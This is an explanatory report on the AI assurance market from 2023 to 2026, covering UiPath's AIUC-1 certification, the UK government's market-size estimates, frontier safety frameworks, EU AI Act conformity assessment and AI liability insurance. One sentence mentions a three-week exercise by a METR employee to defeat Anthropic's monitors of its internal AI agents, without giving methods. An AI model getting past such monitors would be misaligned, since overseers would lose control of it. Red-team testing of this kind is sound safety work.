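# The AI assurance and audit market, 2023–2026: its size, its suppliers and its link to frontier safety frameworks

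## What AI assurance is and who sells it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system, or the organisation behind it, to do what its maker claims. The word "assurance" comes from accounting, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces its spread into cyber security and quality management. Its sellers range from the largest accounting networks to companies of a few people. Non-profit groups and government institutes also test the most capable AI models.

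Since 2023 the developers of those models have also published frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The assurance market and the frameworks mostly concern different companies.

### One engagement, from customer to certificate

UiPath, a software company listed in New York, sells AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out office work on their own, such as processing payments, handling patient data or making purchasing decisions. A hospital or bank buying one cannot easily inspect how it works. UiPath already held a certificate for how it manages AI, but its customers wanted more evidence of how the agents behave in practice, according to Schellman's *How UiPath Is Building Trust in Agentic AI with AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). UiPath therefore had its agent products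 assessed against AIUC-1, a certification standard that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. UiPath (2026) announced the certification in March 2026.

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), takes five elements of an assurance engagement from accountancy, and the UiPath case has all of them. One is a relationship between three parties. The responsible party is UiPath, which answers for the agents. The practitioner is Schellman, a US accounting firm that specialises in security audits. The assurance user is the customer, who relies on the result but takes no part in the work. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from another vendor, Fin, also lists boards, regulators and procurement teams as likely readers of the result.

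The subject matter is the agents and the rules and safeguards UiPath applies to them. The criteria are the requirements of AIUC-1. The evidence came from Schellman's audit of UiPath's policies and controls, and from tests in which outside evaluators ran the products through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The conclusion is the certificate, which Fin says lasts 12 months, provided that technical testing continues at least every three months.

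The announcement gives the number of scenarios but not how many the agents failed, so a customer who sees nothing else learns fairly little. Schellman writes that the tests helped UiPath find places to strengthen its safeguards, which suggests that they exposed some weaknesses. The roles also overlap more than the three-party scheme implies. AIUC wrote the criteria, and under its partnership with Schellman it also conducts the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. UiPath was a "founding technical contributor" to the standard that Schellman and AIUC then used to assess the company.

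### The forms of assurance

UiPath has bought or undergone most of what the market sells, so its record helps to keep the terms apart.

A technical evaluation, such as the 2,000 scenarios, measures how a system behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluation produces a measurement, such as the share of attacks that an agent resisted, but somebody still has to set the criteria for whether that share is good enough.

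In an audit, an independent party tests a system or organisation against stated requirements and reports a conclusion. Schellman's examination of UiPath's policies and controls was an audit, and would have been one without any attacks on the agents. CDEI also describes narrower types, including bias audits, which look for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, and compliance audits, which check whether a company follows its own policies, outside regulations or the law.

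An attestation is a formal report by an accountant, under professional standards, on whether a subject meets stated criteria. One example is a report under SOC 2, the American accounting profession's scheme for reporting on a service provider's controls. In a Type 2 examination, such as the one UiPath completed for its cloud service in 2021, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers only their design on a given date. The Type 2 report gives the accountant's opinion, describes the tests and lists any exceptions found. The industry also uses "attest" more loosely. Schellman's chief executive said the firm "can attest" that UiPath earned its AIUC-1 and ISO certifications through rigorous evaluation, although neither is an attestation in the accountant's sense.

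A certification is a statement by an assessor that a product, an organisation or a person meets a published standard. UiPath has one for the organisation and one for its agents. UiPath (2025) announced that Schellman had certified its management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, and the AIUC-1 certificate followed five months later. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, ISO/IEC 42001 validates the company's governance system, while AIUC-1 is designed to validate that the agents behave safely in real conditions. The description of AIUC-1 is generous, because a test of 2,000 scenarios is evidence only about those scenarios and others that closely resemble them. Neither certificate covers the skill of UiPath's staff. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard applies to a management system and cannot certify a person's competence.

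Accreditation concerns the assessor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it as an assessment of whether an organisation can certify, test or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this in the UK. Its American counterpart, ANAB, accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, and the British Standards Institution advertises accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

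AIUC-1 has no such outside check. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Buyers therefore need to ask who accredited an "accredited" assessor.

Advice helps a client improve, and only the client relies on it. A consultant who drafted UiPath's AI policies would be giving advice. The UK government distinguishes assurance from advice by whether there are criteria to assess against: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This test is useful, but work done against a standard is often advice too. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, recommends that companies begin with a gap assessment, which compares their current practice with the standard's requirements. The findings go to the company so that it can close the gaps before the audit. By CDEI's five elements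 this is still advice, because no third party relies on the findings.

### Who does the checking

The same test can be first-, second- or third-party assurance depending on who runs it. When UiPath's engineers attack one of their own agents before release, the assurance is first-party. A bank that runs its own trials on an agent it plans to buy is doing second-party assurance. Schellman's audit is third-party because Schellman neither built the agents nor uses them.

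Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements about its own systems may rest on full access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while outsiders often lack the access they need to assess the risk. Outside assessors can have commercial interests too. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may look less closely. Schellman lists its "long-standing relationship" with UiPath among the reasons it got the work.

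Five kinds of organisation do most of this checking.

Accounting firms follow the audit profession's standards and have the authority to sign attestation reports, and many also sell advice. The largest are the Big Four networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Sensiba lists smaller firms, such as BDO and Grant Thornton, among the auditors for AIUC-1.

AI assurance is a core business for specialist companies, which sell tests, audits, software or a mix of these. Those in the UK are mostly small or very small, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

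AI developers that sell assurance tools are the largest group in DSIT's count of UK suppliers. A customer that runs one of these tools on a system it built is still doing first-party assurance.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, an American research group, study whether the most capable models could cause severe harm and, more recently, how well developers control those models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this engagement the first of its kind.

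Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test leading models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes with finding safety problems that developers then addressed.

DSIT excludes non-profit organisations from its market figures because they provide no commercial services. The figures therefore omit some of the closest scrutiny of frontier developers.

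### What an assessor tests against

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, from design and development through deployment to continuous improvement. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, and an accredited body can then certify the management system.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF) is voluntary guidance that any organisation can use to identify, measure and manage AI risks. It has no direct certification path, so an assessor can report only how far a company's practice matches it.

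The SOC 2 criteria apply to companies that run systems or handle data for others. They cover security and, if the company includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Zeltser notes that they leave out risks specific to AI agents.

AIUC-1 covers six areas, according to the Cloud Security Alliance: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The standard is voluntary for vendors of AI agents, and because it does not define "AI agent", the vendor decides what counts as one.

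The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and places the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies to companies that provide or deploy AI systems in the European Union, wherever they are based, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

Frontier safety frameworks differ from all of these because each developer writes and publishes its own, which applies only to that company. They cover severe risks from the most capable models.

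### What a frontier safety framework contains

In a frontier safety framework, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for it, and states which safeguards must be in place once a model has it. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

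METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. All twelve include measures to limit misuse of a deployed model, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Fewer make the harder commitments, with nine setting capability thresholds and eight giving conditions under which the company would halt development. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks focus more on risks in particular domains than on catastrophe.

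These documents would be difficult for an auditor to use as criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative rating by an advocacy group, found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The company being audited can also change the criteria. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) traced commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated about a third of it. The overall weakening is clear enough, and it matters more now that the EU's code of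 practice for general-purpose AI and a California law both rely on the frameworks.

By Zhu's count, still only twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks in September 2026, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The list does not include UiPath, or the hospital or bank that buys its agents. Such companies deploy or build on models that others have trained, and they have made none of the promises a framework contains. Yet they are the more typical customers for assurance. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key sectors for the UK's specialist firms. It counts more than 500 suppliers in the UK alone, far too many for twelve developers to keep in business.

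The two groups of companies are connected through the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. AIUC-1 includes due diligence on vendors, but this falls far short of an audit of the developer.

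## The UK government's estimates of the market's size

In November 2024 the UK government published its first estimate of the size of the UK's AI assurance market. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services, and that this work contributed £1.01 billion to the economy and employed 12,572 people. Later statements about the market's size mostly repeat these numbers.

The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it. A testing company that invoices £1 million and spends £300,000 on computing and subcontractors has a GVA of £700,000. GVA is therefore smaller than turnover and is not comparable with the sales figures in commercial market reports.

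DSIT divides the 524 firms into four groups: 225 AI developers, 182 "diversified" firms, 84 specialised assurance companies and 33 "in-house adopters". The specialised companies contribute £0.36 billion of the GVA, and the other 440 firms contribute the remaining £0.65 billion.

### How Frontier Economics made the estimate

The figures come from Frontier Economics, a consultancy that DSIT commissioned to size the market and assess its prospects. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists what appears to be the contract, worth £159,725 and running from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024, so the estimate was about half a year old when DSIT published it. It also predates AIUC-1. DSIT wrote at the time that the UK had no fully active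 certification scheme for AI assurance, so the £1.01 billion largely excludes the kind of certificate that UiPath bought.

The definition of assurance was broad. The contract notice covers "a range of tools and services" that help to evaluate and measure systems, and the results may go to people inside or outside an organisation. DSIT's report sorts what suppliers sell into two groups: consulting, training and procedural tools that help a company plan its assurance and set up the right processes, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. The total therefore includes a good deal of advice and first-party assurance.

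DSIT's main report gives Frontier's results and leaves the method to an annex. AI assurance companies are hard to count. Perspective Economics' *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*, part of the government's wider research on AI companies, explains that the UK's official classification of industries has no code for AI, so nobody can look up even AI companies as a whole in the national statistics. Frontier had faced a similar problem in 2021, when it counted firms that check the quality of data. For that study, commissioned by the Open Data Institute, the researchers used software that reads the websites of more than two million UK businesses, and added news, social media and company records, according to the institute's *Data assurance market*. A similar search would have suited the 2024 count, although DSIT's report does not indicate whether Frontier used one. Such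 searches are good at finding young companies, but they depend on what companies write about themselves, so a consultancy with a web page on responsible AI can look like a supplier even if it has never had a client.

Most of the 524 firms also do other work, and the totals imply that Frontier Economics counted only some of their employees. DSIT classes 60% of the firms as small or medium-sized, which in Britain usually means fewer than 250 employees. If the other 210 or so are large, they have more than 52,000 employees between them, over four times the 12,572 jobs in the estimate. Frontier's report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, supports this reading by describing the £1.01 billion as the contribution of AI assurance "activities". DSIT's statement that the 524 companies "employ" 12,572 people is therefore misleading.

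The estimate is sensitive to the share of each firm's activity that Frontier assigned to assurance. For example, a developer with 1,000 staff might sell a tool for monitoring models among other products. An analyst would have to judge how many of those staff work on assurance, and choosing 60 rather than 20 would triple the firm's contribution to the total. Firms outside the specialised group account for 64% of the GVA. If Frontier had assigned half as much of these firms' activity to assurance, the total would have been below £0.7 billion.

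### What the headline measures

Specialised companies and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The remaining 4%, about 500 people, work at 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of two to three people per firm. That is very few if the diversified group includes the big accounting and consulting firms, as its name suggests. Either those firms had hardly begun this work in early 2024, or the count left out much of it. In either case, the breakdown is a poor guide to the accounting firms' share.

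A minority of the specialised companies, the larger ones, probably produces most of the group's £0.36 billion in GVA. Most specialised companies are small or very small, yet their average contribution is £4.3 million. A microbusiness with nine staff would add only about £0.7 million, based on the whole market's GVA of about £80,000 per worker.

DSIT classifies a company as "specialised" by what it sells, not by whom it checks, so the £0.36 billion is not an estimate of the market for independent assurance. The figure may include sales of software that developers run on their own models, and it leaves out any independent audits by diversified accounting firms. Assurance need only be "part of" a specialised company's core offering, so the figure may also include income from other work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes third-party firms as "a relatively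 small portion" of the market but gives no percentage.

Independent checking and advice are also hard to separate within a single engagement. In 2024 the DRCF, a forum where UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services, interviewed assurance providers. Many offer to fix the weaknesses their assessments find, and the larger providers tend to be closely involved in the fixing. A £100,000 contract may therefore pay for a few weeks of testing and several months of remedial advice, and the full amount can count as assurance. Fewer people have audit experience than the size of the industry suggests. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit.

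The total excludes assurance by non-profit and academic organisations, as well as the assurance public bodies do for themselves. Karner and colleagues interviewed people in defence, policing and national security and found that the intelligence agencies still do most of their assurance in-house, using outside tools only for specialised tasks. The police outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, a public research body, which subcontracted a private company. Under DSIT's rules, that subcontract might count towards the market, but an equally thorough in-house review by an intelligence agency would not.

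GVA also does not measure quality, so a company selling tools that could cause harm counts towards the £1.01 billion like any other. The roadmap describes the quality of the goods and services on sale as "currently unclear", and DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mention, recommend or use metrics that could cause harm.

### 524 firms or 161

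The roadmap gives two different counts of companies. In the foreword, the minister refers to "over 524 companies", which presents an estimate as a minimum. A few paragraphs later, the government writes that its November 2024 analysis "identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The main report of that analysis does not include the figure of 161.

No combination of the four published groups adds up to 161, so the 161 firms must cut across the groups or come from a different tally. The phrase "UK-based" suggests that they are the firms with headquarters in Britain and that the other 363 are foreign companies selling there. Only 31% of suppliers would then be British, which is low but not absurd, since the British share was 48% in a later government study of a related market, the security of AI systems. Frontier may instead have identified 161 firms by name and estimated the rest.

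Whichever is right, 161 is not the number of third-party assurers. A British developer that sells monitoring software would count as "UK-based" even though it isn't independent of the systems its software monitors, while an independent American auditor with a London office would not.

### From 17 specialised firms to 84

DSIT found 84 specialised AI assurance companies, compared with 17 in the government's 2023 study of the AI sector, and concluded that this part of the market had "grown significantly in the space of 2 years".

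The two numbers come from studies with different aims. Perspective Economics' *Artificial intelligence sector study*, carried out with the data company glass.ai and the pollster Ipsos, profiled AI companies in general. The researchers used language models to search websites, news, social media and official sources for firms that fitted an agreed list of AI activities, then matched those firms to company records. An auditor that examines other companies' AI but builds none could easily fall outside such a list. Frontier looked specifically for assurance companies, so it would have found more of them in the same year and economy.

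The government's growth figures also make the fivefold rise in the number of specialised companies look doubtful. Frontier's forecast, worked through below, implies that the whole market had been growing by about 18.5% a year, or 40% over two years, an increase of about £0.29 billion, to £1.01 billion. If the specialised companies' output had also risen fivefold, from about £0.07 billion to £0.36 billion, it would account for all of that increase. The combined output of the other 440 firms, including all the AI developers, would then not have grown in the two years when generative AI spread rapidly. New companies start small, so output may have grown more slowly than the number of companies, but the comparison gives some reason to think that the earlier study missed existing firms.

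DSIT also says that 80% of the UK's specialised firms show "growth signals", a term its main report does not define. The specialised market probably did grow, since interest in AI was rising quickly, but the amount of growth cannot be worked out from the counts of 17 and 84 firms.

### How much more customers might buy

DSIT also estimates that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion a year more than the market's current turnover. Frontier Economics reports that the people it interviewed think the market is below its potential. It supports this view with four barriers drawn from the features of the market and from economic theory: unequal information, benefits that go to people who do not pay for the assurance, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failures. These barriers are good reasons to expect too little assurance, but they do not show how large the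 shortfall is.

The gap is measured in turnover and the £1.01 billion in GVA, so the two cannot be added to give total demand. DSIT's main report omits the turnover figure. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts AI companies' revenue at £23.9 billion and their GVA at £11.8 billion, a ratio of about two to one. If the ratio is similar in assurance, turnover was around £2 billion and possible demand somewhere between £3 billion and £7 billion. This conversion is rough, and the demand range represents possible spending, not signed contracts.

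### The forecasts for 2035

The government has published two forecasts for 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion, both in GVA. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the annual growth each requires over eleven years is

(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5%

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30.4%

| Year | At 18.5% a year | At 30.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £1.01 billion | £1.01 billion |
| 2026 | £1.4 billion | £1.7 billion |
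| 2030 | £2.8 billion | £5.0 billion |
| 2035 | £6.5 billion | £18.8 billion |

If the £1.01 billion figure is for 2023, which is possible given the dates of Frontier's contract, the annual growth rates fall to 16.8% and 27.6%.

Frontier extrapolated the £6.53 billion by assuming that the market would keep growing at a rate similar to that of the previous five years. It explained that this could happen even if many of the current barriers remained. At 18.5% a year, the market would have been worth about £0.43 billion in 2019, when few companies had heard of AI assurance. Growth rates from such an early stage often fall as a market gets larger, though they can rise if a technology spreads suddenly, as AI has since 2022.

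The government has not always presented the figure as an extrapolation. In the body of its report, DSIT agrees with Frontier that the market could reach £6.53 billion with many barriers still in place. In the executive summary, the figure depends on whether "opportunities to drive future growth are realised", and in the foreword the minister writes that the market could exceed it "if action is taken". The accompanying press release was titled *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*. Readers could easily take the £6.53 billion to be the result of government policy, although Frontier expected most of it to come from the existing trend.

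The £18.8 billion figure appeared in the September 2025 roadmap. In the foreword, the minister writes that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion" by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", but gives no source or calculation. In a statement to Parliament the same month, DSIT put it at "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum. The figure is not in Frontier's public summary, and Karner and colleagues cite only the roadmap for it. It may come from a high-growth scenario in Frontier's work, because the roadmap lists an economic analysis of the market among its sources and Frontier wrote that policy could bring "the higher growth rate", but this is a guess. Until the government publishes the calculation, the figure deserves much less weight than the £6.53 billion.

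The case for a higher figure is that assurance is what DSIT calls a "derivative product", because companies that use more AI have more of it to check. The AI sector's revenue grew by about 68% in 2024, according to the sector study. DSIT also cites a prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, but that is more than thirty times the revenue the sector study found for 2024, so it is a weak basis for any forecast.

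Spending on assurance need not rise in step with AI. Karner and colleagues found that defence and security organisations with strong technical skills tend to do their own testing, while those with fewer skills rely on contractors. Companies that become expert in AI may therefore buy less assurance, and better software may let one assessor do the work of several. The forecast is also partly circular, because it assumes that companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI, and the government promotes assurance as a way to overcome them. A shortage of trusted assurance would slow AI adoption, and therefore the growth in spending on assurance.

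The lower forecast would make AI assurance in 2035 about 1.6 times as large as the UK's cyber security industry was in 2019, and the higher one would make it almost five times as large. The UK government reported in 2021 that the cyber security industry had employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion in 2019. The minister's foreword to the 2024 study gives the same "nearly £4 billion" as the value of the UK's "assurance ecosystem for cyber security", which is apparently the same estimate under a narrower name.

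### The missing recount

The government does not appear to have replaced its 2024 estimate. In June 2026, DSIT's page for the study showed no updates since the day of publication. That month, the trade association techUK quoted the 2024 figure and a forecast of "nearly £19 billion by 2035" in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. It repeated both in *One year on*, the programme for an event in September 2026, and described the market as "growing fast". techUK leads the industry advisory group of the government's assurance consortium, so it would probably have used newer figures if there were any.

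The claim of fast growth therefore rests on a single measurement. A recount at the end of 2026 would not settle which forecast is more accurate, because the two forecasts differ by only £0.3 billion at that point, and a change in the share of developers' work that counts as assurance could easily produce a difference of that size. A useful recount would have to apply the 2024 definitions to the same kinds of firm and publish third-party assurance separately.

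### Why other estimates do not help much

The UK's AI sector study counted 5,862 companies and 86,139 jobs in 2024. The assurance market has about 9% as many firms and 15% as many jobs, but the two counts partly overlap. Most of the 225 developers probably appear in both, so adding the totals would count them twice. An accounting firm that audits AI may appear only in the assurance count.

Computer Weekly called the sector study's definition of an AI company "capacious" and noted that it includes Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group. The number of companies in scope rose by 58% in one year, and "diversified" companies, which do other things besides AI, produced most of the increase in revenue. Some of that growth comes from established businesses adding AI to what they already sell. The assurance market could grow in the same way if consultancies relabelled their existing work on risk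 and data protection as AI assurance.

A narrower count covers companies that protect AI systems from attack. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 of them, with a median of 16 staff in the UK. It used automated web analysis and classification, which it calls an "experimental methodology". DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, which presents the same research, reports that 48% have their headquarters in the UK and 38% in the United States. A company that attacks a model to find its weaknesses belongs both in this group and in AI assurance. Nobody has published the overlap, so the 66 can't be added to the 524 or subtracted from them.

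Counts of related markets are larger, mostly because those markets are defined more broadly. Frontier's 2021 study of data assurance found 890 firms with 30,000 staff, more than Frontier later found in AI assurance. The Data City's *Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a commercial database, lists 920 UK companies in AI services, a category that includes advice, deployment and maintenance as well as safety and assurance.

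International estimates differ even more. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites, alongside the UK figures, a market study that values the global market at $1.63 billion in 2023 and $276 billion in 2030. The UK's £1.01 billion was worth about $1.3 billion at the exchange rates of the time, which would be more than three quarters of the world market. The UK's share of sales would be even higher, because the £1.01 billion is GVA and the global figure presumably measures sales. The two studies cannot be measuring the same thing. The global forecast also assumes very fast growth, with the market more than doubling every year for seven years.

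The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a paper on Britain's prospects, uses the global study's term, "AI assurance technology". Its press release said that UK companies making AI products safer and more reliable could unlock over £18 billion a year by 2030. This is close to the government's £18.8 billion, but the two figures differ in date and definition. The market would have to grow by about 62% a year from Frontier's starting point to reach £18 billion by 2030, and even the government's higher forecast implies only £5 billion by then.

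DSIT's claim that the UK leads its rivals needs similar caution. DSIT found that the British market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France relative to each country's GDP in 2023, which does not mean that it is larger in absolute terms. The comparison may also favour Britain because "AI assurance" is largely a British term. DSIT notes that American guidance uses the term "AI risk management", and a search for companies that sell "assurance" would miss American firms that do the same work under that name.

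## Why organisations buy AI assurance, and why many do not

Organisations buy AI assurance when a customer asks for it, when a law requires it, or when they worry about paying for harm that their AI causes. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* traces demand for independent assurance to these three sources and concludes that demand falls short of the value assurance offers. The Partnership, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies, co-hosted a workshop on the subject in Glasgow in 2026. There, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps, according to Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*

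### When a customer asks

For a software vendor, the commercial motive to buy assurance usually arises during a sale. A hospital considering an AI agent, for example, sends the vendor a questionnaire about how the agent handles data, who has tested it and what happens when it makes a mistake. A public body may put similar questions in a tender. The vendor can answer each customer separately or, as UiPath did, pay for a certificate that covers many of the questions at once.

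A certificate is worth its price to the vendor if it wins or speeds up enough contracts. Vendors therefore have reason to buy the assurance that customers recognise, which may not be the kind that reveals most about the system. In focus groups for DSIT, members of the public judged technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks, and did not always want to know how the assurance worked. Assurers told Pratt that monitoring after deployment is the service customers request least. That makes commercial sense, because a certificate mainly helps the vendor until the customer signs, but an agent may fail later.

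It is hard to tell how many customers ask for such evidence, and much of the testimony comes from sellers. In *Covering AI*, Dawson (2026) writes that Fortune 1000 companies now require their AI vendors to carry insurance for AI risks, but Dawson works for Armilla, which sells that insurance. DSIT's economic analysis found that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation, a motive that is weak when customers never hear about the harm.

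Governments could create demand through their own purchasing. DSIT planned to make AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool based partly on ISO/IEC 42001, part of government procurement. But a supplier could satisfy that requirement without paying an outside assessor.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to carry out a "conformity assessment" before putting the system on the market. The assessment shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

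This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. Six days earlier, the law firm Cooley reports, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

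Article 43 of the Act specifies who carries out the assessment. When it requires an outside assessor, this is normally a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the task.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
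| Other stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore check its own product, prepare the documents and sign the declaration of conformity. The law requires this assessment, but it is still first-party assurance. Outside assessment is the norm only for regulated products. Much of that work will probably go to established product certifiers, because the Act lets the bodies that already assess these products assess their AI too, if they are competent to do so. For biometric systems meant for police or migration authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

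Wahl (2026), who also works for Armilla, expects in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that the Act's mandatory assessments will create "hard demand". This prediction is too strong if it means demand for independent assurance. The postponement could even reduce that demand, since a provider of biometric systems that would have needed a notified body in 2026 may be able to assess itself against finished standards in 2027. The Act will still create work for consultants, lawyers and software companies, because a provider that signs its own declaration is responsible for errors in it.

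The DRCF found that British buyers of assurance increasingly look to the EU AI Act, and to New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, when they decide what to buy.

### Liability and insurance

A company that fears a lawsuit might buy an audit to prevent the harm it could be sued for, or to have evidence to show a judge. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), examines both motives. AIUC, which sells certification and insurance for AI agents, employs Trout and two co-authors.

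In American negligence cases, a court may compare the cost of a further precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

For example, if $50,000 of testing would cut the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point, its expected benefit is $100,000, and skipping the testing would count against the company. Trout and colleagues think that a certificate will almost never decide such a case, although the records behind it may help the defence. They also expect American courts to refer to the NIST AI RMF more than to ISO/IEC 42001, because in cyber security they already favour a free NIST framework over the equivalent ISO standard. A company that buys assurance to defend itself in court may therefore benefit more from detailed test records than from a certificate.

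Insurance can make a company pay now, through its premiums, for the risk of a future lawsuit. Many existing policies do not mention AI, so a company may be covered for AI risks that its insurer has not priced. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some are now removing it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The wording took effect in January 2026, and any American insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors.

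A company that finds such an exclusion at renewal can bear the risk itself or buy a separate AI policy. The insurer may want to see test results first, and AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against its own standard. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers took a visible position in 461 of the combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, left the matter open in 28% and excluded it in 20%. The percentages are based on public claims and are not weighted by how many policies each insurer sells, so they do not show what share of companies has lost cover.

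Wahl hopes that insurers will charge less to companies that have bought independent assurance. The discount would have to be large to pay for an audit. If a company pays $100,000 a year for cover and an audit costs $60,000, a 10% discount saves it only $10,000 a year. The company would have a much stronger reason to buy an audit if its insurer refused to sell it a policy without one.

So far, insurers are poorly placed to do either. The Partnership on AI warns that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", because it depends on many of the things that assurance lacks. An insurer cannot reward safer systems until someone can measure safety. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* adds that an external scan reveals nothing about an agent's authority or approval limits, and that policyholders resist sharing internal data in case the insurer uses it against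 them in a dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look for weaknesses, because they may become liable if they find one and do nothing about it. Many see no urgent problem, and so have little reason to insist on an audit. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately.

### What British business leaders knew

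The best-known evidence on UK demand is a government-commissioned survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. The consultancy DG Cities ran it online with the pollster YouGov (DG Cities, *Assuring AI*). *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports the results together with 30 interviews in finance, human resources and self-driving vehicles.

Only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with UK regulations. The reasons for discomfort included a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%) and of assurance techniques (50%). Respondents knew some of those techniques much better than others:

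| Technique | Familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
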